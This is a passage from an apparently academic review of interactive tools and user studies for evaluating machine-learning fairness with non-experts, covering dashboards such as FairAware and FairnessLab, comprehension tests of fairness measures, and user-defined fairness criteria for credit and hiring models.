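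Demographic categories can also miss differences that affect how people judge fairness. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that people's political views and personal experience of bail decisions influenced which features they thought were fair to use in those decisions. A panel with equal numbers of men and women could still include nobody who has been refused bail or a loan.

### Getting ratings that reflect the model

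A designer can test how much a screen affects ratings before relying on them. One way is to randomly assign people to four versions of the tool, pairing each of two layouts with each of two models, one of which is known to be biased. If switching layouts changes the ratings about as much as switching models, as in the study by Kaufman and colleagues, the ratings are not yet a good guide to the model. Anyone comparing several models should also keep the layout, wording and order of information the same for each.

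Some questions should have an obvious answer, because people who get them wrong may not have understood the task. Van Berkel and colleagues included features with no sensible connection to the decision, such as a defendant's height, and most participants rejected them.

Warnings need more care because people follow even false ones. A tool could collect a first rating without a warning, then show the measured gap and ask again. The first rating would show what people noticed for themselves, and the second would show how they judged the gap once they knew about it.

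Wang and colleagues advise anyone who evaluates algorithms through user feedback to measure or model how a favourable outcome affects raters' judgements. The tool must therefore record whether each rater was approved. It could also ask people to judge strangers' cases as well as their own, since the investment experiment suggests that self-interest matters less when people choose for someone else.

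Statistically removing the effect of the outcome from people's ratings can also remove some evidence of bias. If a biased model refuses more people in group B, their low ratings are partly a response to refusals that the bias caused. It is safer to report the ratings of approved and refused people separately for each group, next to the approval rates.

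## Showing fairness measures to non-experts and testing what they understand

Showing approval rates next to people's ratings helps only readers who understand the rates. Most researchers who build fairness-evaluation tools for non-experts have explained the measures and then asked people which ones they prefer, but few have checked whether people understood the explanations.

### Three measures explained to parents and social workers

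For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues interviewed 12 people about a model that labels children as high or low risk for maltreatment. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using a similar model in 2016 to help staff decide which calls to a child abuse hotline to investigate. Eight participants were social workers or social work students, and four were parents. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system, so the study lacks the views of the people with the most at stake.

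Participants used an interface with three views. One showed a bar chart of the model's performance for any groups they chose, with a sentence describing the chart. Another put two cases side by side. The last arranged all the cases by their distance from a chosen one:

distance = √(Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)²)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the two cases' values for feature i, and wᵢ is the weight the user gives that feature. This measures similarity better than FairHIL's correlation does, because the distance is zero only if the cases match on every feature the user cares about.

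The researchers explained the measures with drawings of children sorted into high-risk and low-risk boxes. In one drawing, the model labelled 75% of infants and 50% of adolescents as high risk, which violates demographic parity. Participants then said whether a fair model should meet each of three requirements for five attributes, such as the child's age and the family's race.

| Requirement | Meaning in this setting | Answers in favour |
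|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The model is equally accurate at identifying high-risk and low-risk cases in each group | 66.7% |
| Demographic parity | The model labels the same share of each group as high risk | 43.3% |
| Unawareness | The model does not use the attribute | 41.7% |

The 66.7% support for equalized odds comes from only 12 people, eight of whom supported it for all five attributes and four for none. Describing it as equal accuracy may have raised support, since few people would object to that. But participants generally objected to making the model less accurate for one group to match another, which is one way to achieve equalized odds.

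The answers are hard to interpret because participants understood the questions about demographic parity and equalized odds in at least three ways. Some thought the researchers were asking whether equal rates are enough to make a model fair, others whether unequal rates always make a model unfair, and others whether developers should force the rates to be equal. Someone who prefers equal rates but accepts a small gap might say yes to one of these questions and no to another, so two people with the same opinion could give opposite answers. Some participants also called a prediction unfair only because they thought it was wrong about that child.

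Burda and van Otterloo (2026), in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, avoided technical terms by turning the principles behind the measures into statements that people could agree or disagree with. Their survey's 51 responses showed broad support for equal error rates and mixed views on demographic parity, much like the interviews about child maltreatment. Unlike the interviews, the survey also showed broad support for leaving protected attributes out of the model. The setting may explain this difference. Only two of the 12 people interviewed by Cheng and colleagues wanted the model to ignore a child's age. Age matters in that setting because a young child is less able to tell anyone about abuse. Few people would say that an applicant's gender matters to a job in the same way.

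### Testing lay people on the rules

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, scored their participants' understanding of the measures, which Cheng and colleagues did not do. They ran two online surveys of 147 and 349 people, whose education and ethnicity roughly matched those of the US population. The surveys presented each measure as a rule that a decision-maker had to follow, and did not mention algorithms.

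In the first survey, all participants read about demographic parity as a rule for giving out job offers, staff awards or lollipops for school art projects. In one lollipop question, they had to work out that if 10 of the 100 children whose parents were artists got a lollipop, 20 of the 200 other children had to get one. Participants got an average of 6.2 of the nine questions right. Guessing would have given them about 4, because seven of the questions had only two possible answers.

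The second survey used only job offers and gave each person one of four rules. After the researchers dropped questions that did not fit well with the rest, the average score was 53%. Guessing on the remaining questions would have scored about 40%, so many people had learned little from the explanation.

People did worst on a version of equal opportunity under which the same share of qualified men and qualified women should be rejected. Several participants did not understand why a manager would reject qualified people at all. The wording may have been harder than the idea, because the rule could just as well be stated in terms of who succeeds. If 30% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women are rejected, 70% of each group get an offer.

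Half the participants in the second survey said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas of fairness, although the instructions told them to use only the rule. These participants were also less likely to explain the rule correctly. Saha and colleagues conclude that they used their own ideas because they did not understand the rule, not because they disliked it.

Confidence did not reliably predict understanding. In the first survey, people who were more confident that they could apply the rule scored higher (a correlation of 0.39), but there was no such relationship in the second. In both surveys, people who objected to the rule tended to score higher, though the link was very weak in the second. A measure may therefore poll well partly because some respondents have not understood it.

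### FairAware's measures and pages

Saha and colleagues tested people on one rule at a time, whereas a working tool shows several measures at once, and its users are meant to act on them. Verheyden and colleagues built the FairAware dashboard to study whether people can do this. They write that nobody had tested this with earlier research prototypes. Their claim holds for scored tests, but in *I think this is fair* (2025), researchers had participants think aloud and asked follow-up questions to check that they understood the measures. Nine of those participants said learning the measures and terms took considerable time and effort.

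FairAware is for human resources (HR) employees and job seekers. It displays the results of a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers, so it can reveal whether some groups hear about fewer jobs. Fifteen people contributed to the design, including inclusion experts, HR employees and a job seeker. The researchers also met every two weeks with a company of over 15,000 employees.

The dashboard gives three of its four measures simpler names. It calls demographic parity "group balance", the disparate impact ratio (with the most favoured group as the comparison) "impact ratio", and counterfactual fairness "what-if fairness". It leaves the name of the fourth measure, consistency, unchanged.

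Two of FairAware's four measures depend on suggestion rates, and none compares error rates. Verheyden and colleagues say they chose group balance because it matches human intuition, and cite Cheng and colleagues as evidence. But in that study, demographic parity got much less support than equalized odds, which FairAware leaves out.

| Page | What users can do there |
|---|---|
| Information | Read a definition, example, strength and limitation of each measure |
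| Home | See the three groups with the most bias, or look up any group or combination of two attributes |
| Experiment | Change the weight of each measure, or redefine groups such as age ranges |
| Causal Analysis | See which attributes are linked to each other and to the quality of a match |
| Extra Data Insights | See how many people are in each group, and rank groups on one measure |

Feedback from early users led to two useful changes in the design. At first, the main score showed the amount of bias, so a lower number was better. One person found this confusing, so the researchers turned it into a fairness score. Two others did not understand a note about the 80% rule, so the researchers removed it and let the colours show whether a ratio was too low. Removing the note makes the screen simpler, but users lose the only clue that the warning colour is based on a convention.

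FairAware also hides the results of very small groups. In the interviews, two of five people overlooked a warning about group size and interpreted the figures as usual, so the dashboard now shows only the group's name, its size and a note that there is not enough data. This protects candidates' privacy and avoids the problem with FairHIL's cards, where a group of three applicants can top the list by chance. But it can also hide unfair treatment of people in small groups. About 47 of the 10,000 invented candidates in FairAware's dataset would be Syrian women, and a minimum group size of 50 would hide their results.

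### One score for four measures

FairAware converts the four measures to a common scale and combines them into an overall fairness score:

overall score = Σ (weight of measure × converted value), with weights that add up to 100%

In a simple conversion, which may differ from FairAware's own, group balance starts at 100 and loses one point for each percentage point separating the group's suggestion rate from the average. The conversion multiplies impact ratio and consistency by 100. What-if fairness starts at 100 and loses one point for each percent of people whose result would change.

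Suppose the program suggests a vacancy to 62% of men and 48% of women, the same rates as in the earlier loan example. Suppose it also suggests one to 55% of candidates aged 54 or over, which is the average, and to 58% of the most favoured age group. All these figures are invented.

| Measure | Women | Converted | Aged 54 or over | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group balance | 7 points below average | 93 | At the average | 100 |
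| Impact ratio | 0.77 | 77 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Consistency | 0.95 | 95 | 0.90 | 90 |
| What-if fairness | 0% would change | 100 | 20% would change | 80 |
| **Overall, equal weights** | | **91** | | **91** |
| Overall, 60% on impact ratio and 20% on what-if fairness | | 85 | | 92 |
| Overall, 60% on what-if fairness and 20% on impact ratio | | 94 | | 86 |

With equal weights, women and older candidates both score 91. Women hear about far fewer vacancies than men. Older candidates hear about almost as many as anyone else, but one in five would have had a different result with a different recorded age. A recruiter who saw only the score could not tell which problem to fix.

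The other two rows show that the choice of weights determines which group looks worse. The conversion also affects the scores, and users cannot adjust it with the sliders. If group balance lost five points instead of one for each percentage point, women would get 65 on that measure and 84 overall, with the same program decisions and weights.

A good result on one measure can also hide a bad result on another. Verheyden and colleagues created a known bias by giving the women in their dataset two fewer skills on average. The program compares candidates' skills with those a vacancy requires, so changing only a woman's recorded gender should not affect her match. Women would then get a perfect what-if score, which would raise their overall score and make the planted bias look smaller.

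FairAware displays all four measures next to the overall score. The designers kept them visible after one person warned that users might not click through to see them. The overall score still misled some people during the design interviews. One person asked whether 77% meant "that 77 out of 100 people get treated fairly".

### What 70 people understood

Verheyden and colleagues tested FairAware online with 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. Participants completed a nine-minute tutorial, took a test, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes, and then retook the test. While using the dashboard, they had to name the group that faced the most bias on an attribute of their choice, set the weights to suit their own views, and look for other attributes that might have influenced the bias.

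The test had nine questions, including what an impact ratio of 0.75 means and what would happen to the overall score if a group's balance went from 1.3% to −20% (it would fall). Almost half the marks were for explanations in participants' own words.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Named the most disadvantaged group | 42 of 70 |
| Gave an unclear answer, usually an attribute such as "gender" instead of a group | 14 of 70 |
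| Gave an incorrect answer | 14 of 70 |
| Median test score before using the dashboard | 39.6% |
| Median test score afterwards | 43.2% |
| Correlation of felt understanding with familiarity with fairness measures | 0.51 |
| Correlation of felt understanding with test score | 0.26 |

The count of 42 correct answers slightly understates how well the dashboard worked, because only four people clearly named the wrong group. Most of the others who didn't answer correctly gave vague answers or confused a group with an attribute, which a clearer question might have prevented.

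Test scores rose by only about half a mark out of 12.5, a change that was just barely significant (p = 0.041). No control group took the test twice without using the dashboard, so the improvement could have come from seeing the same questions again. HR employees did no better than job seekers on any of the main outcomes, which suggests that knowing how hiring works does not by itself help people read fairness measures.

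People tended to feel that they understood the dashboard if they already knew about fairness measures, graphs or statistics, and if they found it less demanding to use. Their test scores were much less closely related to any of this. One confident participant explained an answer by writing only "because it is very clear", while some people who doubted themselves gave good explanations. The correlations are imprecise because there were only 70 participants. The 95% range is roughly 0.31 to 0.67 for familiarity and 0.03 to 0.47 for test scores, so the true difference could be small.

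Some of the gap between felt and tested understanding may also come from the questions. The researchers measured felt understanding with statements about using the system, such as knowing what to do to get advice from it. One statement began "Even though I don't understand exactly how the system works". The test was mostly about how the overall score works, so a participant could truthfully say that she knew how to use the dashboard and still fail to explain the score.

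The format of the test also mattered. Before using the dashboard, 40 people chose the right meaning of an impact ratio from a list. The next question asked them to explain the term themselves, and 16 of them scored zero even though they could still see the list. Some had probably guessed, while others may have understood the idea but struggled to express it. The median score of 43.2% does not show that most people fell short of an adequate standard, because the test is new and includes some deliberately hard questions, and nobody has yet established what that standard would be.

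### Finding the worst group without understanding why

Neither participants' test scores nor their own sense of how well they understood predicted whether they would correctly name the most disadvantaged group. Participants who spent longer on the task did better (p = 0.011). Verheyden and colleagues call time spent the only significant predictor, but they also report that successful participants were younger (p = 0.020).

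Because of the layout, people could succeed without understanding the measures. The Home page lists the three groups with the most bias, colours bad results red and gives every group an overall score. To find the worst-off group for an attribute, a user only has to look for the lowest number.

This is a strength of the dashboard, since an HR employee who spots a low score can ask a specialist to investigate. But an answer counted as correct if it matched the dashboard's score under the weights the participant had set. The task therefore shows that people can read the score, but it doesn't test whether they can judge if the score identifies the right group. In the example above, a user who put most of the weight on what-if fairness would correctly report that older candidates were worse off than women, and might never learn that the answer depended on the weights.

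Understanding matters more when people have to choose those weights, which they do on the Experiment page. Fourteen people said this page helped them most, including one who finally understood the overall score by seeing it change, while eleven said it helped them least, often because they had not yet absorbed the measures. Participants who found the Home page most helpful averaged 58% on the final test, against 39% for everyone else, but people who already understood the score may have got more out of that page.

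More time might help, as Verheyden and colleagues suggest, but the study does not establish this because the researchers did not assign people to shorter or longer sessions. Careful people may both take longer and answer better. A single session may also have been too much to take in. Participants rated the mental demand at 6.2 out of 7, and 22 of the 70 said they felt overwhelmed. The data were synthetic and nobody's job depended on the answers, so people might try harder with real candidates. But they would also face biases that no researcher had planted, and nobody would know the correct interpretation.

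### Short comprehension checks

Verheyden and colleagues recommend building quick questions into the dashboard. For example, a pop-up could ask whether the overall score would rise or fall if a group's balance gets worse, and show a short explanation to anyone who answers incorrectly. They have not tested this, but research on other types of explanation gives some idea of what it could achieve.

What users say about an explanation can be a poor measure of how much it helps them. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim a US state pension. Some got useful explanations after each attempt, others got explanations with no new information, and the rest got none. People were equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation, but those who had received useful ones made smaller errors in a later test than those who had received uninformative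 ones.

A test can also make people more realistic about what they know. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied how 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers interpreted explanations of individual AI decisions. Participants felt less sure that they understood the model after the researchers tested them.

People may judge their own understanding more realistically without knowing more. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) compared two groups of trainee teachers in a physics course. One group only watched a video about energy, while the other also spent up to 30 minutes applying its content to new examples. The exercise lowered felt understanding from 3.60 to 3.30 on a five-point scale. Felt understanding correlated with test scores at 0.36 in the exercise group and 0.21 in the video-only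 group, a difference that could be due to chance. Test scores were almost identical, at 49% and 50%. A single pop-up may not improve scores either, since up to half an hour of exercises did not.

Designers should not treat a fall in people's confidence in their understanding as a failure. *Better Together?* (2024) describes earlier research in which very detailed explanations improved people's test results but made them feel they understood less. Participants in the paper's own study said that after seeing how much there was to know, they judged their understanding by a higher standard.

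Doctors face a similar problem when patients consent to treatment. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study in Romania, found that how well people thought they understood consent information differed from how well they actually understood it. It suggests a technique called teach-back. As *Teach-back* defines it, a professional explains something, asks the patient to explain it back, corrects any misunderstanding and checks again. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods appeared to work best, particularly those with feedback or teach-back.

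FairAware's proposed pop-ups would correct people but not test them again, and would ask them to recognise an answer instead of explaining it. The 16 people who picked the right definition but could not explain it show how much misunderstanding a multiple-choice question can miss. A better check might be to ask a recruiter to explain why women have a lower score than men, correct the explanation, and then ask about another group. This would take longer, and someone would have to judge the answers, so it makes most sense just before a person sets weights or recommends a change to the program.

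### Weighting opinions by test score

Verheyden and colleagues suggest that when an organisation combines many opinions into one policy, it should give more weight to people who understand the fairness measures. Their worry about people who misread the measures is reasonable, because a confident one could persuade a whole group to adopt a bad policy.

However, the study's results give little support to this remedy. People with higher test scores were no better at finding the most disadvantaged group, and the study did not test whether they chose better weights. Without such evidence, an organisation that adopted the remedy would be rewarding skill at the test itself.

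Weighting by score would also shift influence towards people with more education. In the second survey by Saha and colleagues, having a bachelor's degree was associated with a score 14 points higher than not finishing high school. If the two groups averaged 59% and 45%, graduates' opinions would count, on average, 1.3 times as much as those of people who had not finished high school. Saha and colleagues point out that people with less education may suffer most from biased systems and already have more trouble arguing their case. Testing whether people can calculate an impact ratio also doesn't measure what they know from being turned down for jobs.

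A low score on a comprehension test may be due to the explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) argues that misunderstandings of AI explanations do not come from users' thinking alone. The test can also be wrong. Verheyden and colleagues define the impact ratio so that low values signal unequal treatment, but they also give the example of people who think a high ratio means an algorithm is fair, and say it means the opposite. A comprehension check based on that passage would reduce the influence of people who had understood the measure.

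Using the checks to decide who needs help would be fairer. If a job seeker accepts an overall score of 77% because she thinks it means 77 of 100 people get fair treatment, the tool can correct her and ask for her opinion again. Her new answer should count as much as anyone else's, even if she still accepts the score. If many people fail the same question, the designers should first try rewriting the explanation, for instance by describing equal opportunity in terms of the qualified people who get an offer.

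## Letting people choose or write their own fairness criteria

A loan applicant can understand every number on a dashboard and still think it measures the wrong thing. To define her own criterion, she needs to choose which groups or features to check, which measure to apply, and how much inequality to tolerate. For example, she might require that approval rates among repayers differ by no more than 5 percentage points between two groups. The lender from the earlier example would pass, because it approves 90% of repayers in both groups. It would fail if she applied the same threshold to demographic parity, where its gap is 14 points.

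Researchers have inferred people's criteria from their judgements, offered them a menu, and helped them write their own.

### Inferring a measure from comparisons

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tried to find out which fairness measure people follow without first teaching them any. They recruited 100 crowd workers to judge algorithms that predict reoffending and another 100 to judge ones that predict skin cancer. Each question showed the race, gender and true outcome of ten invented people, along with the predictions two equally accurate algorithms made about them. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory and explained why.

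The program considered four measures: demographic parity, equal error rates, equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong) and equal false negative rates (the share of true positives that the algorithm misses). It gave each a starting probability of 25% and updated the probabilities after every answer:

new probability of a measure ∝ old probability × chance that a follower of that measure would give this answer

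In the program's model, people usually pick the algorithm that is more unequal on their own measure, but sometimes make mistakes. Suppose followers of demographic parity would pick algorithm 1 80% of the time, and followers of any other measure would pick it 40% of the time. If a participant picks algorithm 1, the probability that she follows demographic parity rises to 40%, and the probability for each other measure falls to 20%. If she picks algorithm 2, the probability for demographic parity falls to 10%, and the probability for each other measure rises to 30%.

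A question helps identify a person's fairness measure only if at least two of the four measures would lead to different answers. The program therefore searches 9,262 possible questions for the one likely to help most. In simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way were enough to identify a person's measure, while random questions took at least 600.

Demographic parity matched 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other measure matched more than 4%, and the remaining participants could not be confidently matched to any measure. When Srivastava and colleagues removed demographic parity from the list and added two other measures, about half the participants matched none of them. This supports the original result because it shows that the program does not assign everyone to one of the available measures regardless of fit.

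Demographic parity may have fit people's choices best because it is the easiest measure to see. It requires only counting predictions, while the others require comparing each prediction with the true outcome. When the researchers tested this with a screen that calculated all the rates, demographic parity fit the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. They describe this as a majority in both scenarios, but 9 of 20 is less than half.

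In a forced choice, a participant has to call one algorithm more discriminatory even if she thinks both are acceptable or both are terrible, so her answers don't show how much discrimination she would accept. They also don't show how much accuracy she would give up for equality, because the two algorithms were always equally accurate. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues offered an algorithm that was 89% accurate for women and 99% for men, one that was 86% accurate for both, and one in between. More people put accuracy first when the stakes were high. But the equal algorithm was also worse for women, so some people may have rejected it out of concern for women.

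People's preferences about fairness can change with context. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, participants rated cancer-detection models for two racial groups. They favoured equal accuracy when they knew nothing about the groups, or knew that models trained separately on each group were equally accurate. When the separate models differed in accuracy, for instance 88% and 78%, participants often thought it fairer to preserve the gap.

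### Choosing from a menu

*I think this is fair* gave 26 people without AI expertise a menu of eight fairness measures, and nobody picked demographic parity. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, participants assessed a credit model trained on 1,000 German loan records. They ranked the features on which they wanted to prevent discrimination, chose or described a measure for each, and set thresholds. The researchers did not tell participants how the model would rate them, so that a good or bad result would not influence their choices.

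The table shows the six most popular features, with a leading choice of measure for each.

| Feature | People who chose it (of 26) | Leading measure | Average threshold for that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | Custom | Varied widely |
| Foreign worker | 21 | Equalized odds | 3.2% |
| Age | 20 | Counterfactual fairness | 6.0% |
| Registered telephone | 15 | Counterfactual fairness | 4.75% |
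| Number of dependents | 12 | Conditional statistical parity | 3.5% |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 | Custom | Varied widely |

AI experts who use these records usually check only gender, age and foreign-worker status. Participants chose six features on average, and between them they chose all of the 20 features except the amount of credit. Many objected to features that seemed irrelevant to repayment. One called the use of telephone registration "nonsense", an understandable objection because the records are old enough to list amounts in Deutschmarks. Others thought a bank should not judge how people want to spend a loan.

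Twenty of the 26 participants used different measures for different features. They often chose counterfactual fairness for features they thought should make no difference, such as age or having a telephone. For foreign-worker status, some preferred equalized odds because it covers both applicants who would repay and those who would not. Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having similar savings. It appealed to participants who thought having dependents matters only in combination with income or savings. Most custom measures combined two or more measures from the menu.

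These choices do not refute the earlier finding about demographic parity. Srivastava and colleagues offered only group measures, so their participants' answers could not match counterfactual fairness, the most popular choice in this study. This study's menu also described each measure's strengths and limitations, which may have put people off demographic parity. The researchers excluded four other participants who cared about which features the model used rather than its results, so the study can't show how many people would choose an outcome measure at all.

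Participants' thresholds seem strict compared with the two conventions the researchers cite, a 10% difference between groups and the 20% shortfall allowed by the four-fifths rule. The comparison is rough because the same percentage means different things for different measures. Each average in the table also comes from at most six people, and one participant would have tolerated 40%.

A strict threshold can also require more precision than the data allow. One screen in the prototype compared 81 men and 15 women who had been in their jobs for over four years. The model rated 91% of the men and 93% of the women as good credit. A different result for one woman would change the women's rate by almost 7 percentage points, about twice the average threshold for this measure. Participants set their thresholds without seeing how much meeting them would reduce accuracy or increase loan refusals, so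 the thresholds are better evidence of what people hope for than of what they would accept in a real trade-off.

### Why people object to a feature

The objections to telephones and loan purposes fit an earlier study of criminal-risk prediction. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information used by COMPAS, a commercial tool that helps American judges decide on bail. These included current charges, school grades and friends' arrests. Most respondents considered half of them unfair to use.

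The researchers proposed eight properties that might explain these judgements:

- whether the information is reliable
- whether it is relevant
- whether it is private
- whether the person chose it
- whether it causes reoffending
- whether using it could trap people in a vicious cycle
- whether using it leads to unequal results between groups
- whether membership of a group causes it

In a pilot survey, people cited relevance in 74% of their answers. A simple model predicted with over 85% accuracy whether a person would call a feature fair, based on that person's ratings of the eight properties. The last two properties, which concern discrimination, did not contribute significantly to the prediction. A tool that lets people check only for gaps between groups would therefore miss most of the reasons they give.

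Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people disagreed mainly about a feature's properties, such as whether it causes crime, and much less about how those properties bear on fairness. They hope that data could settle some of these factual disputes. Data may settle disputes about reliability, but causal questions are harder. For example, automatically drawn causal graphs contain doubtful arrows. People may also rate a feature as less relevant because they already dislike it.

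### From plain words to a formula

People who object to how a model uses a feature need a way to turn that objection into a test. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, built a prototype for this and tried it with 18 people who had no AI training, using the same German credit records. Participants first described fairness in their own words. A researcher then explained eight existing measures, and participants turned their ideas into criteria with the help of four modules:

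| Module | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Use a measure | Pick features, mark which values to protect, and choose one of the eight measures and a threshold |
| Combine measures | Join measures with "and" or "or", give them weights, or set an order of priority |
| Invent an outcome measure | Build a probability from predictions, true outcomes and conditions on any feature |
| Set procedural rules | Require that a feature has no influence, a set importance or less importance than another, or that everyone goes through the same process |

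Participant 6, a 26-year-old woman who worked in education, feared that the model had "a built-in bias against women". She did not mind if it received gender as an input, provided that two people who were otherwise identical got the same prediction. This is close to the usual test of counterfactual fairness. When she wrote her criterion, however, she added demographic parity:

decision(x, woman) = decision(x, man) for every applicant

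AND

share of women rated good credit = share of men rated good credit

The second line goes well beyond her description, because a model that passes the first can still rate fewer women as good credit. She said a totally fair system should "satisfy all of them", meaning the measures. She may have wanted equal results all along, or she may have got the idea from the menu.

She said she would like to set the threshold at zero, although she doubted that this was realistic. In small groups, a difference of zero can be almost impossible for arithmetical reasons. With 81 men and 15 women, the two shares can be equal only at 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

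### What people built and how much help they needed

The 18 participants wrote 47 criteria between them:

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing measure | 15 | 8 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers |
| Combined measures | 8 | 6 | Participant 6's criterion for gender |
| New outcome measure | 6 | 5 | Equal chances for foreign and other workers, among people with bad credit and short loans |
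| Procedural rules | 18 | 12 | Gender and age have no weight, and credit history has the most |

In Luo and colleagues' study, two thirds of participants wanted to control how the model uses features, which few fairness tools allow. The evidence is weaker for their conclusion that people strongly preferred to define their own criteria. Of the 47 criteria, 32 were not existing measures, but 18 of those 32 were procedural, and the menu contained no procedural measures, so anyone who cared about procedure had to write a rule. Of the 29 outcome criteria, 15 used an existing measure unchanged.

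These procedural rules can be hard to interpret. A rule that credit history must outweigh savings makes sense only if the program puts both features on a common scale, because the weight on savings is much smaller when savings are measured in Deutschmarks than in thousands of Deutschmarks. The prototype scores procedural fairness as the share of rules that the model follows. A model that follows three of five rules scores 60%, but adding five rules that it already follows would raise the score to 80% without any change to the model. The rules also leave out most of what lawyers mean by a fair procedure. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes the objection that machine learning researchers focus too narrowly on the algorithm and should examine the system around it and how people use it.

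Participants scored 88.9 out of 100 on average in a ten-question multiple-choice test after the session. They rated their workload at 7.0 out of 21 on average, but this includes physical demand, which was low because they worked at a screen. Mental demand averaged 11.9. The test score is much higher than those in the FairAware study, but the tests differed, and these participants had about 95 minutes with a researcher who could explain things. Eleven of the 18 also had a master's degree.

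When the prototype could not express a participant's idea, the participant described or sketched it, a researcher turned it into a criterion and programmed it on the spot, and the participant confirmed it. The prototype could not exclude a feature from training or set a criterion based on overall accuracy, and these two types account for 13 of the 47 criteria. When no real applicants fitted a participant's chosen group, the program generated artificial ones and based the result on them.

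Translating a person's criterion into a formula can also introduce errors that no one notices. Luo and colleagues describe the criterion about foreign workers as covering loans of up to one year, but their formula covers loans of up to 24 months. A participant who can't read the formula would have trouble catching the error. A tool would be safer if it showed the person a few applicants whom the criterion includes and a few whom it excludes, and asked whether that is what they meant.

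### Starting from moral questions

FairHIL's builder for custom measures asks users to write formulas themselves, which Luo and colleagues think is difficult for people without AI expertise. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *FairnessLab*, present a tool that derives the formula from answers to six questions:

1. How much does each decision benefit or harm the decision-maker?
2. How much does it benefit or harm the people affected?
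3. Which groups should the tool compare?
4. Which people have a claim to equal consideration?
5. Is the goal equality or some other distribution?
6. How much of the decision-maker's benefit should give way to fairness?

The lender's figures show how the second and fourth answers determine the measure. The model approves 54 repayers and 8 non-repayers in group A, and 36 repayers and 12 non-repayers in group B.

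| Value of a loan to the applicant | Who has a claim | Average benefit in A and B | Resulting measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for anyone approved | All applicants | 0.62 and 0.48 | Demographic parity |
| +1 for anyone approved | Those who would repay | 0.90 and 0.90 | Equal opportunity |
| +1 if repaid, −1 if not | All applicants | 0.46 and 0.24 | None of the standard ones |

The third row counts a loan that someone cannot repay as a harm, which the standard measures ignore. The answer to the fifth question can also change which model someone prefers. Suppose another model gave both groups an average benefit of 0.20. Someone who wants equality would prefer it, but someone who wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible would keep the original, where that group's average benefit is 0.24. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) also describes prioritarianism, a principle that gives extra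 weight to benefits for the disadvantaged group.

FairnessLab then plots possible decision rules by their benefit to the decision-maker and their fairness. It highlights the rules where neither can be improved without worsening the other, so users can see how much benefit the decision-maker would lose under their criterion. The people who set thresholds in *I think this is fair* could not see this. Applicants could probably answer the question about harm better than most programmers, since they know what a default would do to them. However, Hertweck and colleagues designed the tool for data scientists and developers, and report no test of whether anyone else can use it.

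### Can an organisation use personal criteria?

A bank that collected criteria from its customers could end up with some that break the law, change from week to week or contradict each other.

Letting people choose the criteria carries legal risks. Five of the 26 people in *I think this is fair* did not select gender, and a bank that followed their lists would stop checking for sex discrimination. Criteria that require equal results can also lead to unequal treatment. In FairnessLab's criminal-risk example, one possible decision rule has a cut-off of 0.8 for Black defendants and 0.1 for white defendants, and the law often restricts such differences. *I think this is fair* argues that lay people should assess fairness alongside experts. Experts could then keep the legally required checks and add people's own. But the paper concedes that simply adopting the most popular criteria would not guard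 against widespread prejudices, and calls this an open question. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) raises a similar concern about measures based on which features people consider fair.

People change their minds, though perhaps not by much. Ten of the 26 participants revised their list of features after exploring the measures. Nine of these ten only reordered it, eight of them by moving a single feature. The researchers consider this a normal result of learning more and think long-term tools should allow for it. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) also cites research in which judgements about features were mostly consistent across six settings, including bail and loans, though studies often find that people disagree with one another. Neither of the studies in which people chose or built criteria asked participants again weeks later, which would better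 test whether their choices are stable.

Contradictions are the most serious problem because one person's own criteria can conflict. All eight combined criteria in the 2026 study used "and", so a model had to pass every part. Someone who demanded both demographic parity and equalized odds would reject every useful model whenever the groups repay at different rates. Luo and colleagues suggest using weights or an order of priority instead. Many participants had already accepted some compromise. Of the 18, 13 set priorities among their criteria, and only two of those 13 insisted that a model meet every criterion.

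If the compromise is a rule that any two of three criteria must pass, a bank can choose to fail whichever one is most expensive to meet, which may be the one the customer cares about most. A ranked list prevents this, because the bank has to meet the first criterion before it counts the others. Even with a ranked list, one customer may want the model never to use gender while another wants equal approval rates for men and women, which may be impossible without using gender.

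## Using people's ratings to change the model

Even when a bank has a fairness criterion for its model, someone at the bank still has to change the model to meet it. Some researchers instead let people correct individual decisions, then use those corrections to change the model directly. Users don't have to name a fairness measure, but the researchers still need one to judge whether the corrections helped.

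### Explanatory debugging

The approach comes from research on software that learns from its users, such as email programs that sort messages into folders. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, proposed a two-way exchange in which the program explains a prediction and the user corrects the explanation. If the program files a baseball message under "hockey" because it contains the word "player", for example, the user can make that word count for less, instead of moving messages one by one and hoping that the program infers the reason.

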